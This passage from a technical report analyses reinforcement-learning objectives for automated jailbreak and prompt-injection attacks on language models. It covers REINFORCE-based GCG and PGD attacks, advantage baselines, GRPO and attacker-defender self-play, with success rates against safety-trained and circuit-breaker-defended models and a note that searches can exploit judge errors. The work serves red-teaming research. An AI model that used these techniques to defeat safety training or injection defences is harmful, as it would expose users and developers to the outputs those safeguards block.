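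Both attacks originally maximised the probability of one fixed opening sentence in which the target agrees to help. That probability is a poor measure of success, because a target can agree and then say nothing harmful. In one example, GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60%, but the target, Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, still finished its reply harmlessly.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Let y_1, …, y_K be independent replies to the same prompt, with rewards r_i and scores s_i. The leave-one-out baseline for reply i is the average reward of the other replies,

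b_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j,

and the gradient estimate is

g = (1/K) Σ (r_i − b_i) s_i.

The baseline adds products of the form r_j s_i, where i and j are different replies. Because the replies are independent and the score has mean zero,

E[r_j s_i] = E[r_j] E[s_i] = 0.

All the added products therefore have expectation zero, so E[g] = E[r s] = ∇J and the estimate is unbiased. The proof requires that the replies are independent and that the target generated them with the same probabilities P(y | x) that appear in the score.

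The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to program. The difference r_i − b_i equals K/(K − 1) times r_i − r̄, where r̄ is the average of all K rewards. The factor K/(K − 1) exactly corrects the error from including a reply's own reward in r̄.

*ARMS* (2021) traces the estimator to a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles and to *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019). It became popular for language models after *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used it for training on human feedback. *Back to Basics* likens it to a critic without parameters, estimated afresh at every training step, and found it much more effective than a moving average of past rewards. The baseline takes extra sampling time unless one would have drawn several samples per prompt anyway.

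### Why it helps only when p exceeds 1/K

Each b_i is itself an estimate, and its noise enters the gradient. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that a reply succeeds with probability p, and that the scores of successful and failed replies have the same mean squared length S. Then r_i has variance p(1 − p), while b_i has the same mean as r_i and variance p(1 − p)/(K − 1). Since the two are independent,

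E[(r_i − b_i)²] = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/(K − 1) = p(1 − p) K/(K − 1).

Each term's second moment is this number times S. Without a baseline it is p times S. The baseline therefore reduces the noise only if (1 − p)K is less than K − 1, which means

p > 1/K.

A batch of four replies with one success shows why. Without a baseline, only the successful reply contributes to the estimate. With the baseline, that reply keeps its weight of 1 and each failure gets a weight of −1/3. The squared weights of the failures add 1/3 to the successful reply's 1, so the batch is a third noisier, but the three ordinary refusals provide little information.

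The next table gives the second moment with the baseline divided by the second moment without it. In the last column, the success rate is known exactly, which is the ideal case discussed earlier.

| Success probability p | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 16 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
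| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

This comparison ignores covariance between the terms in the average. The terms are independent without a baseline, so their covariance is zero, but the leave-one-out baseline makes them share rewards, which adds ‖∇J‖²/(K(K − 1)) to the variance. Since ‖∇J‖² is at most p²S for rewards of 0 and 1, the extra variance raises the break-even point from 1/K to at most 1/(K − 1).

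The assumption about score sizes matters more. In the earlier example of two fixed attacks, using even the exact average reward as the baseline increases the variance when p is above two thirds, and *ABC* (2026) gives the same result. A larger K would therefore not help in that case.

When K is small, one can also pool rewards across tasks. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) describes a leave-one-out average over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the gradient unbiased and can greatly reduce variance if the prompts have similar rewards. Rewards in red teaming often differ widely between tasks. If the batch average is 0.3 and a hard task has p = 0.01, the pooled baseline makes that task's second moment about nine times what it would be with no baseline, because the baseline's squared error (0.29² ≈ 0.08) is much larger than the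 reward variance (about 0.01).

### Chosen replies in place of random ones

A well-defended target seldom gives a harmful reply at the start of a search, so most small random batches contain no success and provide no gradient. Jailbreak-R1 had the same problem. Geisler and colleagues also found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so partial successes offered little guidance.

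Each step of the attack uses up to four replies, only one of which is random. Another is a seed, a reply fixed in advance, which is usually the same agreeable opening that the older attacks used. A third is the greedy reply, which the target produces by always choosing its most probable next token. Once the search finds a harmful reply, the method keeps it and uses it as the fourth. As a result, the batch nearly always contains both a reply to move towards and a reply to move away from.

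This gives a usable signal while successes are rare, but it biases the estimate of ∇J. An unbiased estimator can include a chosen reply only if it weights that reply by its probability, since ∇P(y | x) = P(y | x) ∇log P(y | x). For a 25-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of one third, that weight is about one in 850 billion, so the seed would contribute almost nothing. Geisler and colleagues instead give it roughly the weight it would have if the target had produced it. They write that importance sampling could remove most of the bias, but they kept the simpler estimator because it worked well.

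*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) presents an unbiased way to reduce variance by never drawing the same sample twice and correcting for the changed probabilities. This would help an attacker whose target keeps repeating one refusal. It wouldn't give appreciable influence to a reply with a probability of one in 850 billion, and no unbiased method should, because such a reply hardly affects J.

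With the replies and their advantages a_i held fixed, the biased estimate is the gradient of

Σ a_i log P(y_i | x),

a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Doubling a reply's probability from one in a trillion to two in a trillion raises this sum as much as doubling it from 10% to 20%, although only the second change noticeably affects the success rate. This is how the search can make progress long before the target says anything harmful. It is also why progress on the sum doesn't guarantee success. The older objective is the special case with one fixed reply and an advantage of 1.

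A chosen reply's score is a fixed vector that doesn't average to zero, so subtracting a baseline from its reward changes the expected update as well as the noise. The baseline therefore helps determine whether the search makes a reply more or less likely. Neither the proof of unbiasedness nor the 1/K threshold strictly applies to this mixture.

When all the replies in a batch score alike, the plain leave-one-out advantages are all zero and give the search no direction. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues add an imaginary extra reply with a reward of 0.1 to every baseline. With four real replies, the baseline for each is the sum of the other three rewards plus 0.1, divided by four. Each reply then gets an advantage of −0.025 if all four fail, which moves the search away from them, and 0.225 if all four succeed, which moves it towards them.

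If the replies were truly random, the constant would add no bias and would help a little when successes are rare. The modified baseline is smaller and varies less, which lowers the break-even success rate for four replies from 25% to about 16%, neglecting the same cross-terms as before. But an update from four random refusals would still be almost entirely noise. The constant is more useful when the batch includes a greedy reply, because it then steadily pushes the target away from the refusal it currently prefers.

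### Results on 200 harmful requests

Geisler and colleagues tested the method on the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran each attack once per behaviour and judged only the target's greedy reply, up to 512 tokens. The table gives the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded, with the original fixed-reply objective and with theirs.

| Target | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, REINFORCE |
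|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The rate rose in every case. With 200 behaviours, the sampling error of each number is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the increase for PGD on Llama 2 could be due to chance, but the large increases could not. They also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded on 2% of behaviours with the fixed reply and on 23% with the new objective. The rate was 50% when the seed was a harmful reply from an earlier successful attack on the unprotected Llama 3, but this covers only the behaviours for which such a reply existed.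 The protected model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some of the replies the judge counted as successes may be less useful to a real attacker.

For GCG, the same judge supplied the reward and counted the successes, so the search could have exploited its mistakes without lowering the reported rate. The problem is visible in the PGD runs, which used a different judge for the reward. On the first 128 tokens of Gemma 2B's replies, the reward judge counted 96% successes and the test judge 70%. With the fixed reply, which doesn't optimise against any judge, the two counts were 66% and 58%. On Llama 3, the test judge counted fewer successes for REINFORCE than for the fixed reply at 128 tokens (48% against 55%), and more only in the longer replies. REINFORCE still improves substantially on the fixed reply for most targets, but some of the reported GCG successes probably come from exploiting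 the judge's mistakes.

The table compares equal numbers of search steps, but a REINFORCE step takes much more compute. On Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds on an H100 GPU. With REINFORCE, it took 2.6 seconds when replies were short and harmless and up to 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Averaged over the runtime experiment, REINFORCE made each step take 9.4 times as long for GCG and 33 times as long for PGD.

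Geisler and colleagues therefore also plotted success against running time on 50 behaviours, giving the fixed-reply GCG ten times its usual number of steps. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks were ahead at most running times, so the gain is unlikely to have come only from more compute. For PGD, however, they counted successes using the reward judge, which the main results show to be generous.

### A better objective or a less noisy gradient?

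These results show that an objective based on judged replies works better than one based on a single fixed opening. They provide much less evidence about variance reduction, because every run used the leave-one-out baseline and Geisler and colleagues did not measure the variance of the gradient. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a baseline of zero might make the loss easier to compare between steps, since the current baseline shifts whenever the replies change, but they did not test this.

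In the ablation of the sampling method, using GCG on Llama 3, the seed alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding one random reply gave 36%, and extending the seed to the same length as the other replies gave 34%. Adding the remembered harmful reply raised the rate to 56%, and the full mixture with the greedy reply reached 73%. The intermediate runs appear to cover only the 50 behaviours set aside for ablations, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful, but the last two increases are large.

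Random sampling, which the theory of the score-function gradient depends on, therefore brought no gain by itself. With two replies, the baseline reduces noise only if the success rate is above 50%, and early in a search a random reply from Llama 3 is nearly always a refusal. Geisler and colleagues also tried more random replies, which would have reduced both the variance and the biased share of the batch, but they found little improvement after accounting for the extra compute. The two replies that did help were chosen rather than sampled at random. One preserves a rare success so that the search doesn't have to find it again, and the other is the greedy reply, which the final test scores.

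Another experiment separated GCG's two uses of the objective, proposing changes and selecting among them. Random proposals with REINFORCE selection clearly beat ordinary GCG, which uses the fixed reply for both. Proposals from the fixed reply's gradient, again with REINFORCE selection, were enough for strong results. The REINFORCE gradient helped when selection was based on the fixed reply, so it carries some information. But most of the benefit came from selection, and a precise gradient is hardly necessary with hundreds of candidates to choose from.

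Sampling noise has little effect on selection. Within a step, GCG compares all the candidates on the same replies with the same advantages, so an unlucky sample affects every candidate. Geisler and colleagues also drop the random reply at this stage, leaving only chosen replies. This makes selection biased but removes its randomness entirely, and it shortens the total running time by almost a quarter.

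A better fixed reply can achieve much of the same gain. AdvPrefix, a 2024 method, searches for reply openings that suit a particular target. With such an opening, ordinary GCG succeeded on 70% of behaviours on Llama 3, close to the 73% that REINFORCE reached when seeded with the standard opening. Combining REINFORCE with the AdvPrefix opening gave 81%. Against circuit breakers, the better opening alone gave 14% and the combination gave 48%. So a badly chosen reply caused much of the original attack's weakness on the ordinary model, while an objective that could adapt during the search mattered more on the defended one.

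*Claudini* (2026) independently tested both REINFORCE attacks on a fixed compute budget. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the task was to make a model output random tokens and the reward no longer came from a judge of harmfulness.

Random replies may be more useful for finding failures than for estimating gradients. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested five attacks, including the GCG version of REINFORCE, on 100 HarmBench requests and four targets. Ordinary GCG uses less than 0.01% of its compute to generate its single final reply. Shifting some compute from editing prompts to drawing more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, and in the best cases matched the original success rate with a hundredth of the compute. They also found that many common ways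 of optimising the prompt had little effect on how harmful the replies were.

These gains come partly from a more lenient definition of success, since one harmful reply among many is enough. That definition suits a model with millions of users. A prompt that gets a harmful reply 5% of the time will usually fail if only the greedy reply is tested, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 random samples.

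### The comparison with Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack, DJA, that samples heavily throughout its search. In each round, DJA draws 30 to 100 replies from the target, chooses the best of the harmful ones, and edits the prompt to make that reply more likely before sampling again. If 5% of replies are harmful, 30 draws have a 79% chance of including at least one harmful reply. By default, DJA has no baseline and doesn't push the target away from bad replies.

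DJA and a REINFORCE baseline based on the work of Geisler and colleagues were also compared on 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench, with 300 optimisation steps for every method. Averaged over four targets, DJA succeeded on 98.8% of requests and the baseline on 52.5%. The difference was widest on Llama 3, where DJA succeeded on 100% and the baseline on 27%.

The REINFORCE result is strikingly low. Plain GCG reached 42% on Llama 3 in the same comparison, so REINFORCE seemed to make the attack worse, whereas Geisler and colleagues found that it doubled the success rate. The two papers use different requests and scoring. Xiu and colleagues also set a budget of 300 steps, because DJA usually finishes within that number, while Geisler and colleagues used 500 for GCG. Xiu and colleagues list detailed settings for four other attacks, but for REINFORCE they only refer to a formula for a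 modified version of DJA. It is therefore unclear how closely their baseline follows the original, and in particular whether it kept the mixture of chosen replies that the original result depended on.

The scoring also favours DJA. GPT-4o rates replies for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and willingness to comply, and DJA uses those ratings both to choose its target replies and to determine when it has succeeded. Geisler and colleagues had the same kind of advantage in their own GCG results. A request also counts as broken if any reply evaluated during the attack passes. DJA evaluates a new reply after every round, and a prompt with a 10% success rate has a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30 attempts. Xiu and colleagues don't say how many replies they evaluated for each of the other attacks.

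However, repeated attempts can't explain the whole difference. In a larger evaluation on the same requests, the median number of rounds DJA needed on Llama 3 was one, so at least half the requests succeeded on the first evaluated reply, well above 27%. DJA also doesn't seem to win by using more compute. It needed an average of two to eight rounds on these four targets, and its run on Llama 3 took 3.7 hours against 16.1 for plain GCG, although no running time is available for REINFORCE. DJA is probably the stronger attack under this scoring, but it also differs in edit length, optimiser and stopping rule, so the comparison is not a fair test of the leave-one-out baseline or of the REINFORCE objective.

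A modified version of DJA would have allowed a fairer comparison. It keeps the four best replies of a round instead of one, computes leave-one-out advantages with the same imaginary reward of 0.1, and rescales them so that their absolute values add up to about 1. The rest of the attack stays the same, so running both versions would have shown whether several weighted replies guide the search better than a single good one. The estimate would be biased in any case because the replies are chosen, as they are in the work of Geisler and colleagues. Xiu and colleagues give the formula for this version but report no success rates for it.

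## Three ways of centring rewards, compared on one attacker

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first red-teaming experiment in this report that kept the attack fixed and changed only how it computes advantages. The attacker is a 32-billion-parameter model that writes a message and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture, and the message and picture then go to the target, OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judges each reply, scoring it from 1 to 5. Cui and colleagues convert this score to a reward between 0 and 1, and count a score of 4 or 5 as a success.

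Each update used 32 tasks with four attacks per task. Write r for the reward of one attack on task i. The three variants compute its advantage as follows:

- Running baseline: A = r − b, where b is a moving average of all rewards seen during training.
- Batch normalisation: A = (r − m)/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 128 rewards in the batch.
- Group normalisation: A = (r − m_i)/σ_i, where m_i and σ_i come from the four attacks on the same task. This is the rule used in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method first developed for training models to solve maths problems.

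The attacker succeeded on 68.7% of test tasks before reinforcement learning began. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

| Advantage | Success rate after training | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Running baseline | 72.4% (±1.5) | 3.7 points |
| Batch normalisation | 76.8% (±1.1) | 8.1 points |
| Group normalisation | 82.0% (±0.9) | 13.3 points |

Every run made 60 updates, so each variant learned from 7,680 of its own attacks. With the same number of attacks, group normalisation gained more than three times as much as the running baseline. The gaps are about three to five times the variation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Cui and colleagues report that using a different judge, ByteDance's Seed 2.0, left the rates and the ranking essentially unchanged.

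### One batch worked by hand

Suppose a batch has two tasks with four attacks each, and rewards are 0 or 1. Three attacks succeed on the easy task and one succeeds on the hard task. The batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The group means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.433. Suppose also that earlier batches were slightly easier, so the running baseline is 0.6. The last column gives the leave-one-out advantage for comparison.

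| Attack | Running baseline | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, each of 3 successes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Easy task, 1 failure | −0.6 | −1 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Hard task, 1 success | 0.4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Hard task, each of 3 failures | −0.6 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The first two methods give every success the same weight. Group normalisation and the leave-one-out baseline both give the one success on the hard task three times the weight of a success on the easy task.

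Including an attack's own reward in the group mean changes only the scale of the advantage, as it did with sampled replies. With K attacks per task, subtracting the group mean gives (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives this relation. The factor is three quarters for four attacks, and it acts like a slightly lower learning rate when every group has the same size.

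Subtracting a mean shared by all tasks leaves some noise that subtracting each task's own mean would remove. In the example, the batch-normalised advantages add up to 2 on the easy task and −2 on the hard one. On balance, the update makes the sampled texts for the easy task more likely and those for the hard task less likely, even though this difference comes from the tasks, not the quality of the attacks. The effect averages out over many batches, but it adds variance to each one.

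However, a mean of only a few attacks is noisy too. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, where p is a task's success rate, and let B be the variance of p between tasks. If score sizes are unrelated to rewards, the second moment of the gradient is proportional to W + B with a shared mean and to W + W/(K − 1) with the leave-one-out baseline, neglecting the small cross-terms. The task's own baseline is therefore less noisy only if

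B/(B + W) > 1/K.

In other words, differences between tasks must account for more than 1/K of the total variance in reward. With four attacks per task, that threshold is 25%. In the example, their share is exactly 25%, so the two baselines are equally noisy.

In Cui and colleagues' results, the fully trained attacker's success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 45% to 95% across 13 categories of harmful request, and differences between categories account for about 12% of the variance in success. Differences between tasks within a category must add to this, but it is unclear whether the total exceeds 25%. Group normalisation may therefore have performed best for some reason other than a less noisy baseline.

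### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group normalisation also divides by the standard deviation of each group, and this changes the objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of the K attacks on a task succeed, the group's standard deviation is σ_i = √(k(K − k))/K, and the task contributes

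σ_i (s₊ − s₋)

to the update, where s₊ and s₋ are the average scores of its successful and failed attacks. Without the division, the contribution would be σ_i²(s₊ − s₋).

The effect on the objective follows in two steps. A successful attack has an average score of ∇p/p and a failed one has an average score of −∇p/(1 − p), so the expected value of s₊ − s₋ is ∇p/(p(1 − p)) for any mixed group. The expected contribution of the task is therefore w(p)∇p, with

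w(p) = E[σ_i]/(p(1 − p)).

Without the division by σ_i, E[σ_i²] replaces E[σ_i] and the weight is (K − 1)/K for every task, so training maximises the average success rate. Dividing by σ_i makes the weight depend on how hard the task is. In very large groups, σ_i approaches √(p(1 − p)) and w(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Training then maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

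The next table applies this formula to different group sizes. It shows how much weight a gain in success rate receives on a hard task, compared with an equal gain on a task with a 50% success rate.

| Success rate p | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 5.03 |

The weights are symmetric, so a task with a 95% success rate gets the same extra weight as one with 5%. A red-teamer might welcome the extra weight on hard tasks, because finding a first weakness usually matters more than exploiting a known one more reliably. But few would want the same extra weight on tasks the attacker has almost mastered.

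Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) named this effect the "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing by the length of each reply, because that division reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. They removed both divisions together, so the experiment does not show the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation alone.

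When seven of eight attacks succeed, dividing by the standard deviation gives the single failure a large advantage of −2.65, while every advantage in an evenly split group is 1 or −1. The even group still has more influence if the contrast between successes and failures is equally large in both groups, because the formula from Bay and Yearick multiplies that contrast by 0.5 in the even group and by 0.33 in the lopsided one. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.25 and 0.11, so dividing narrows the even group's lead. Some descriptions exaggerate this bias. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, uses a group split seven to one and suggests that such nearly decided groups dominate training.

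Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on 215,608 real maths problems, using the success rates of a Llama model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total gradient without dividing by σ_i and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight and a separate one-parameter policy for each problem, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. After 150 updates, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems was 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of this lead may come from larger steps, since σ_i is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

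With groups of four, as in the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the difficulty bias would almost disappear if rewards were 0 or 1. But their rewards have five levels, which creates a different distortion. Rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 produce the same normalised advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. Yet all four attacks in the first group count as successes and differ by at most one point on the judge's scale, while the second group contains three complete failures and one complete success. If the judge's scores vary randomly by a point, the attacker's training gives that noise as much weight as the difference between complete failure and complete success.

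### Why did group normalisation win?

The experiment compares success rates and does not measure gradient variance, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from lower noise. Cui and colleagues argue that a shared mean dilutes the signal from each task. This is plausible, but batch and group normalisation differ in their divisors as well as their means, and the running baseline has no divisor. A fourth variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, would have separated the effect of the mean from that of the divisor.

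The missing divisor could explain much of the running baseline's deficit. Every variant used the same KL penalty coefficient. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so batch-normalised advantages are at least twice as large as those from a comparable running baseline. The penalty was therefore at least twice as strong relative to the reward signal when the attacker used the running baseline. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size, but it does not correct the balance between reward and penalty. In a separate test with group normalisation, doubling the penalty lowered the success rate from 82.0% to 80.2%, and tripling it lowered the rate to 76.8%.

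All three variants also used the same learning rate. A noisier gradient often needs a lower rate, and the best rate for group normalisation may not have been the best for the others. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate and the penalty separately for each variant, but each run took about 12 hours on 48 H100 GPUs.

Cui and colleagues offer another explanation for the running baseline's weak result, which is that the scale of the rewards drifts during training. A moving average does lag behind a trend. If the mean reward changes by d per update and the average gives each new batch a weight of α, the baseline trails the current mean by d/α. This lag adds its square to the second moment of the advantages. For example, a rise of 0.01 per update with α = 0.05 produces a lag of 0.2, which adds 0.04, while the variance of the advantages is at most 0.25. When rewards are rising, the baseline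 is also too low, which can make the attacker settle too early on whatever it happened to sample, as in the small problems of Chung and colleagues.

But drift is unlikely to have been large here. With the running baseline, the success rate rose by less than four points over 60 updates. If the mean reward rose steadily by a similar amount, the running average would lag behind it by about 0.01 at α = 0.05. The lag would matter more if the average started at zero or moved much more slowly.

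In another ablation, Cui and colleagues computed the score without the tokens their attacker uses to reason before it writes. The score should include those tokens because the attacker samples them too. Without them, success fell to 73.5% (±2.4), training became unstable in all three runs, and they had to stop two early. This error did about as much damage as the worst of the three advantage formulas.

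The ranking may not hold for other attackers or targets. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms on a related problem, using reinforcement learning to remove a model's own safety training instead of teaching it to attack another model. The four were PPO, GRPO, the leave-one-out baseline and REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch and can work with a single sample per task. On HarmBench, they differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points on each of three undefended models, with no consistent ranking. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, REINFORCE++ produced the largest share of harmful replies on all three models (79% to 86%) and the leave-one-out baseline the smallest (68% to 81%).

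Normalising over the whole batch therefore did better there than normalising within groups, the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found. The advantages in GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline, as Feng and colleagues define them, differ only by a constant factor and the division by the group's standard deviation. GRPO was ahead by 3 to 9 points on StrongREJECT, but slightly behind on HarmBench for two of the three models. This is weak evidence that the division helps, and it comes from a task in which the model learns to stop refusing, which may be easier than learning to write successful attacks.

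### When the target is learning too

Drift is a greater problem when the target trains alongside the attacker, because rewards then depend on two changing models. If the target improves faster, attacks that used to succeed begin to fail, so a running average of past rewards is too high. A critic also overestimates success, because it was trained on attacks against earlier versions of the target. When λ is below 1, its outdated predictions also bias the gradient.

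Self-RedTeam avoids this by computing a new mean for every batch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the method, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. Training uses REINFORCE++ and normalises advantages separately for each role:

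A_norm = (A − m_role)/σ_role,

where A is the reward minus a KL penalty on the current and later tokens, and m_role and σ_role are the mean and standard deviation for that role.

Separate means for the attacker and defender matter because the two roles receive opposite rewards for most outcomes. Suppose each game gives 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the attacker wins 80% of games. The attacker's mean reward is 0.6 and the defender's is −0.6, so the mean over both roles is zero. Training with that shared mean would make most of the attacker's texts more likely and most of the defender's less likely, whether or not they were better than that role's usual attempts. With separate means, and after dividing by each role's standard deviation of 0.8, a win gives the attacker an advantage of 0.5 and a loss gives it −2, while a successful defence gives the defender 2. Subtracting the separate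 means also removes 36% of the second moment of the rewards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found the separation "critical" for training one model in both roles, though their main ablations do not include a run without it.

The attacker's success rate fell during training as the defender improved. The same attack earns less reward against a stronger target, so the drop does not show that the attacker became worse. A reward curve from joint training is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's skill unless someone also tests the attacker against a fixed target.

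Computing a new mean for each batch removes the lag but doesn't account for differences between tasks. Self-RedTeam trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the attacker may find one kind much easier than the other. Group normalisation deals with both problems because all attacks in a group concern the same task and are made against the same version of the target.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender as separate models. They first trained the attacker alone, because an untrained attacker failed so often that its rewards gave the defender little to learn from. Their method, AdvGRPO, then alternates between the two models, freezing one for ten updates while the other learns. Rewards shifted for about 500 steps before settling. AdvGame was an earlier joint-training method, and its developers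 had found GRPO unstable in this setting, but all of Bullwinkel and colleagues' ablation runs were stable.

AdvGRPO combines several rewards, including one for the target's reply and one for the quality of the attack prompt. It normalises each reward within its group, adds the results with chosen weights, and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. Adding the raw rewards first would let the one with the largest spread dominate. But normalising each reward separately can magnify small differences within a group, including random variation in the judge's scores. With a single reward, if only a fraction f of groups contain any differences in reward, normalising over the batch also multiplies those groups' advantages by about 1/√f, so they roughly double when f is a quarter.

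In conversations of up to five turns, each turn is a separate example in the group. This breaks the independence that the leave-one-out proof requires, because the rewards of later turns depend on the opening message and also form part of its baseline. An opening that prepares a later success raises its own baseline, so it receives slightly less credit. The error shrinks as the group grows, and the best multi-turn attacker still reached 91% success on HarmBench against GPT-4.1, compared with 79.5% for the same model trained to attack in a single turn.

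Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested normalising the rewards separately, but measured the effect on the defender. When they used a plain weighted sum instead, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the trained defender rose from 21.8% (±5.4) to 30.4% (±14.9) over three seeds. The spread between seeds is too large to tell whether the change weakened the defender on average.

In Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when the target learned too. A target that keeps learning can make a repeated attack stop earning reward, which changing the baseline does not do. But AdvGRPO's attacker converged on a narrow set of approaches even though its target was also learning, and two methods for keeping its word choices more random did not prevent this.

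## When almost every attack fails: testing strong prompt-injection defences

Against a strong defence, an attacker may make hundreds of attempts without a single success, and the advantage formulas compared above then provide little learning signal. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by attacking defences against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the hidden instruction instead of the user.

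In most of the tests, the target receives a user's request together with a document, and the attacker writes a passage to insert into the document. The passage carries a hidden instruction, such as to advertise a product or to claim that the service is down. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the target's reply follows this instruction, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The attacker is a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can query the target but can't see its weights. The main target is Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model trained to follow the user's instruction over any in the document.

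Pasting the hidden instruction into the document unchanged worked 4% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained with standard GRPO did little better, succeeding 5% of the time.

### Groups without a success

When all K attacks in a group fail, group normalisation provides no learning signal, which was already a problem for Jailbreak-R1. Every reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage has a numerator of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software either adds a small constant to the denominator or sets the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that such a group contributes nothing to the gradient except through the KL penalty, if there is one.

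If attacks on a task succeed independently with probability p, all K attacks in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) adds p^K for the case where all K succeed, but this term hardly matters against a strong defence. The table gives the chance that a whole group fails.

| Success probability p | K = 8 | K = 15 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 86% | 53% |
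| 0.001 | 99% | 99% | 94% |

Yin and colleagues used groups of 15. At a 1% success rate, about 14 groups in 100 would contain a success, and the attacker would learn nothing from the queries in the other 86.

If one subtracts only the group mean, these empty groups don't bias the direction of the estimate, because the few groups with a success make up for the rest. But the estimate is very noisy, because it is usually zero and occasionally large.

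A different baseline would not fix this. With a running average of 0.01, each failure would have an advantage of −0.01, so a group of failures would at least produce an update. However, at p = 0.01, the formulas given earlier put the average score at 100∇p for a successful attack and only about −∇p for a failed one. A failure therefore gives about a hundredth as strong a signal of how to improve as a success does, with a similar amount of noise. A critic, which learns from the same few successes, has the same difficulty. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the general point that if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer, no version of the policy gradient can make progress.

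### One success among eight

Yin and colleagues describe a second difficulty. They argue that even when a group contains a success, the failures dominate the gradient and dilute what the attacker could learn from that success.

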